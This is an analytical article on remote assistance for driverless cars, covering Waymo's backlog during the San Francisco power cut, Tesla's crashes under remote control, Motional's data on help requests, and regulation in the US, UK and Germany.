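A small team can serve a large fleet because cars normally need help at different times. But during the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025, requests about dark traffic signals came in a "concentrated spike", according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

A remote team with plenty of capacity on a normal day can fall behind quickly when requests surge. In an invented example, 70 agents who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, a car joining the queue would wait more than four minutes, probably at a junction.

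Waymo (2026) gave the actual figures to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including some by cars stuck in traffic. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96 percent of cases, and people had to retrieve it in the rest, at most 64. Waymo says the surge in requests began at about 5 p.m., and it suspended rides at 5:55.

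The city's account, in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), starts earlier, at 2:20 p.m., when firefighters reached the failed substation and a Waymo car was blocking the way. The agency identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, because the suspension did not clear the cars already on the street.

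Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars waited as designed, but the design relied on someone answering promptly. More agents would have shortened the queue but not solved every problem. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to clear them in a particular order. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the outage knocked out mobile networks, and remote agents cannot help a car that has lost its connection.

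### When remote staff drive

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote staff steer and accelerate a car in traffic. In its letter, Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for a crew. An operator can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and the software caps the car's speed at 10 mph. Before taking control, staff can nudge the car forwards or backwards, change its route or restart its systems.

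Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA include at least three collisions under remote control. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes one in Austin in July 2025. The safety monitor in the car asked for help, and a remote operator drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence. In January 2026, also in Austin, another operator hit a construction barricade. ArenaEV gives the speeds of these two crashes as 8 and 9 mph. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes a third crash, in May 2026, when an operator helping a car out of a dead-end road drove it into a tree stump.

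The speed cap probably limited the damage, but the crashes happened during the kind of slow manoeuvres that remote driving is supposed to make easier. Tesla does not publish how often operators drive the cars, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. In its March 2026 letter, Tesla also did not answer the senator's question about crashes involving remote staff, although the two Austin crashes had already happened.

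Motorhead counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal crash reports and argues that they cast doubt on Tesla's claim to have reached Level 4. They do if the operator had to take over to get the car to safety, because the system was then relying on a human as a Level 3 system does. They don't if the car had already stopped safely by itself and the operator was recovering it.

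### A safe fleet can still block the streets

Remote staff do two jobs that people often confuse. They prevent harm, for example by telling a car that a school bus is still loading, and they get stopped cars moving again.

A well-designed car can do without staff to answer its questions if it waits safely when nobody answers. In Austin, the car would have been safer with no reply, provided it had stayed put until the bus left. But if the company trains the car to answer its own questions, the car has to be right at least as often as the staff were. Someone or something must also call an ambulance after a crash.

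Without the second job, a fleet could avoid every collision and still be a serious nuisance. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and needs help once every 1,000 miles, or 4,000 times a week. If each stop lasts one minute, the cars block the road for 67 hours a week in total. If each car waits 40 minutes for a crew, the total is almost 2,700 hours, or about 16 stuck cars at any moment. To cause no more obstruction than the one-minute stops did, the cars could get stuck only once every 40,000 miles.

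Crash statistics would miss most of this harm. The delayed ambulance in San Francisco would not appear in a count of injury crashes, even if the delay had injured the patient. A company that wants to remove its remote staff therefore needs to measure how often, where and for how long its cars stop, as well as how often they crash.

### Can requests for help train themselves away?

Motional gives the most specific evidence that requests for remote help change as the software improves. Its letter says that about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles, and about 6 percent in 2026. Motional attributes the drop to better lane changes and obstacle avoidance. It also says that plans its staff have reviewed can become training data and reduce the need for help.

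Such records avoid some of the defects of takeover logs. The agent usually has time to look at the scene before the car acts, so corrections are less likely to come late. The log also records what the car's software was uncertain about. The agent's answers resemble the expert labels in DAgger, except that the car sends no request about hazards it fails to detect. The data can also include wrong answers, such as the Austin reply, from which a model would learn that the bus's signals were off.

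Motional's percentages do not show how much the total number of requests has changed. Suppose its cars made 100 requests per 10,000 miles in 2022, 90 of them about stationary obstacles. The table shows three ways the share could have fallen to 6 percent.

| Scenario | Stationary obstacles | Other requests | Total | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 90 | 10 | 100 | – |
| Other requests stay the same | 0.6 | 10 | 10.6 | −89% |
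| Total stays the same | 6 | 94 | 100 | none |
| Obstacle requests stay the same | 90 | 1,410 | 1,500 | 15 times as many |

The last case is unlikely given the improvements Motional describes, but the percentages alone do not rule it out, because they show only that obstacle requests fell about 140-fold relative to all other requests. Moving to different streets could also have changed the mix of requests.

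Waymo says that improvements to its software have "materially reduced" requests per mile, but it gives no number. Its staffing needs will roughly indicate the size of the reduction. Claims Journal has also covered reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000 cars, which would need about 470 agents on duty at the February ratio. To manage with 70 agents, Waymo would have to cut the work per car by 85 percent.

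Companies can also reduce requests by means other than training. Since the power cut, Waymo has built a system that marks a whole area as blacked out, so the cars there don't each have to ask about every dark signal. Waymo also gets an automatic alert when such requests surge. A company can also reduce requests by making its cars less cautious, which might make them less safe. Falling requests are good evidence of better driving only if crashes, traffic violations and long stops don't rise over the same period.

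### What the law requires

The US has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. NHTSA's exemption for Zoox's robotaxis expressly allows remote help and adds training and reporting requirements, but it covers only Zoox. After the power cut, Cummings argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need rules for how robotaxi companies use remote operations.

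California goes further with rules that require driverless cars to have a communication link, so a remote operator can follow the car's status and talk to passengers, and that set training requirements for remote staff. Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect in July 2026, also requires an emergency phone line and a way for responders at the scene to talk to a remote operator. A company could therefore stop giving its cars driving advice and still need people on call.

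The Public Utilities Commission also requires robotaxi companies to report stops of two minutes or more in which the car needs outside help to proceed. Waymo treats these reports as confidential, although it released its totals for the power cut. SFMTA wants the data made public. It also wants companies to write emergency plans suited to their fleet size and test them with city agencies.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators to take responsibility for journeys with no "user-in-charge" in the vehicle. The operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey, but the Act leaves much of the detail to regulations, whereas Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving explicitly requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres. Removing remote staff completely in Germany would therefore require a change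 in the law, however well the cars drove.

### Cars that people own

If customer-owned Teslas needed as much remote help per mile as Waymo's cars did in February 2026, the 39 million miles they drive on FSD each day would require about 4,800 agents on duty at all times. The number might be higher because customers drive on all kinds of roads, while Waymo chooses where its cars go.

Unlike a robotaxi, a private car often has its owner inside. The owner could sleep while the car drives and, if it stops at traffic cones, wake up and steer around them. This would make most remote help with stuck cars unnecessary without requiring the owner to supervise the driving. It would not work if the car was empty or if everyone in it was drunk, too young or otherwise unable to drive, which are some of the situations in which people most want a driverless car.

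Whether a carmaker can do without remote staff also depends on the car's design. During the San Francisco power cut, emergency workers moved at least four stalled self-driving cars out of the way. Workers could not get into a stalled Cybercab and drive it away, because it has no steering wheel or pedals. A carmaker could more easily do without a remote help desk if it sold cars with normal controls and allowed unsupervised trips only with a sober, licensed driver on board. Owners could then sleep on the way to work, but they could not send the car to collect their children.
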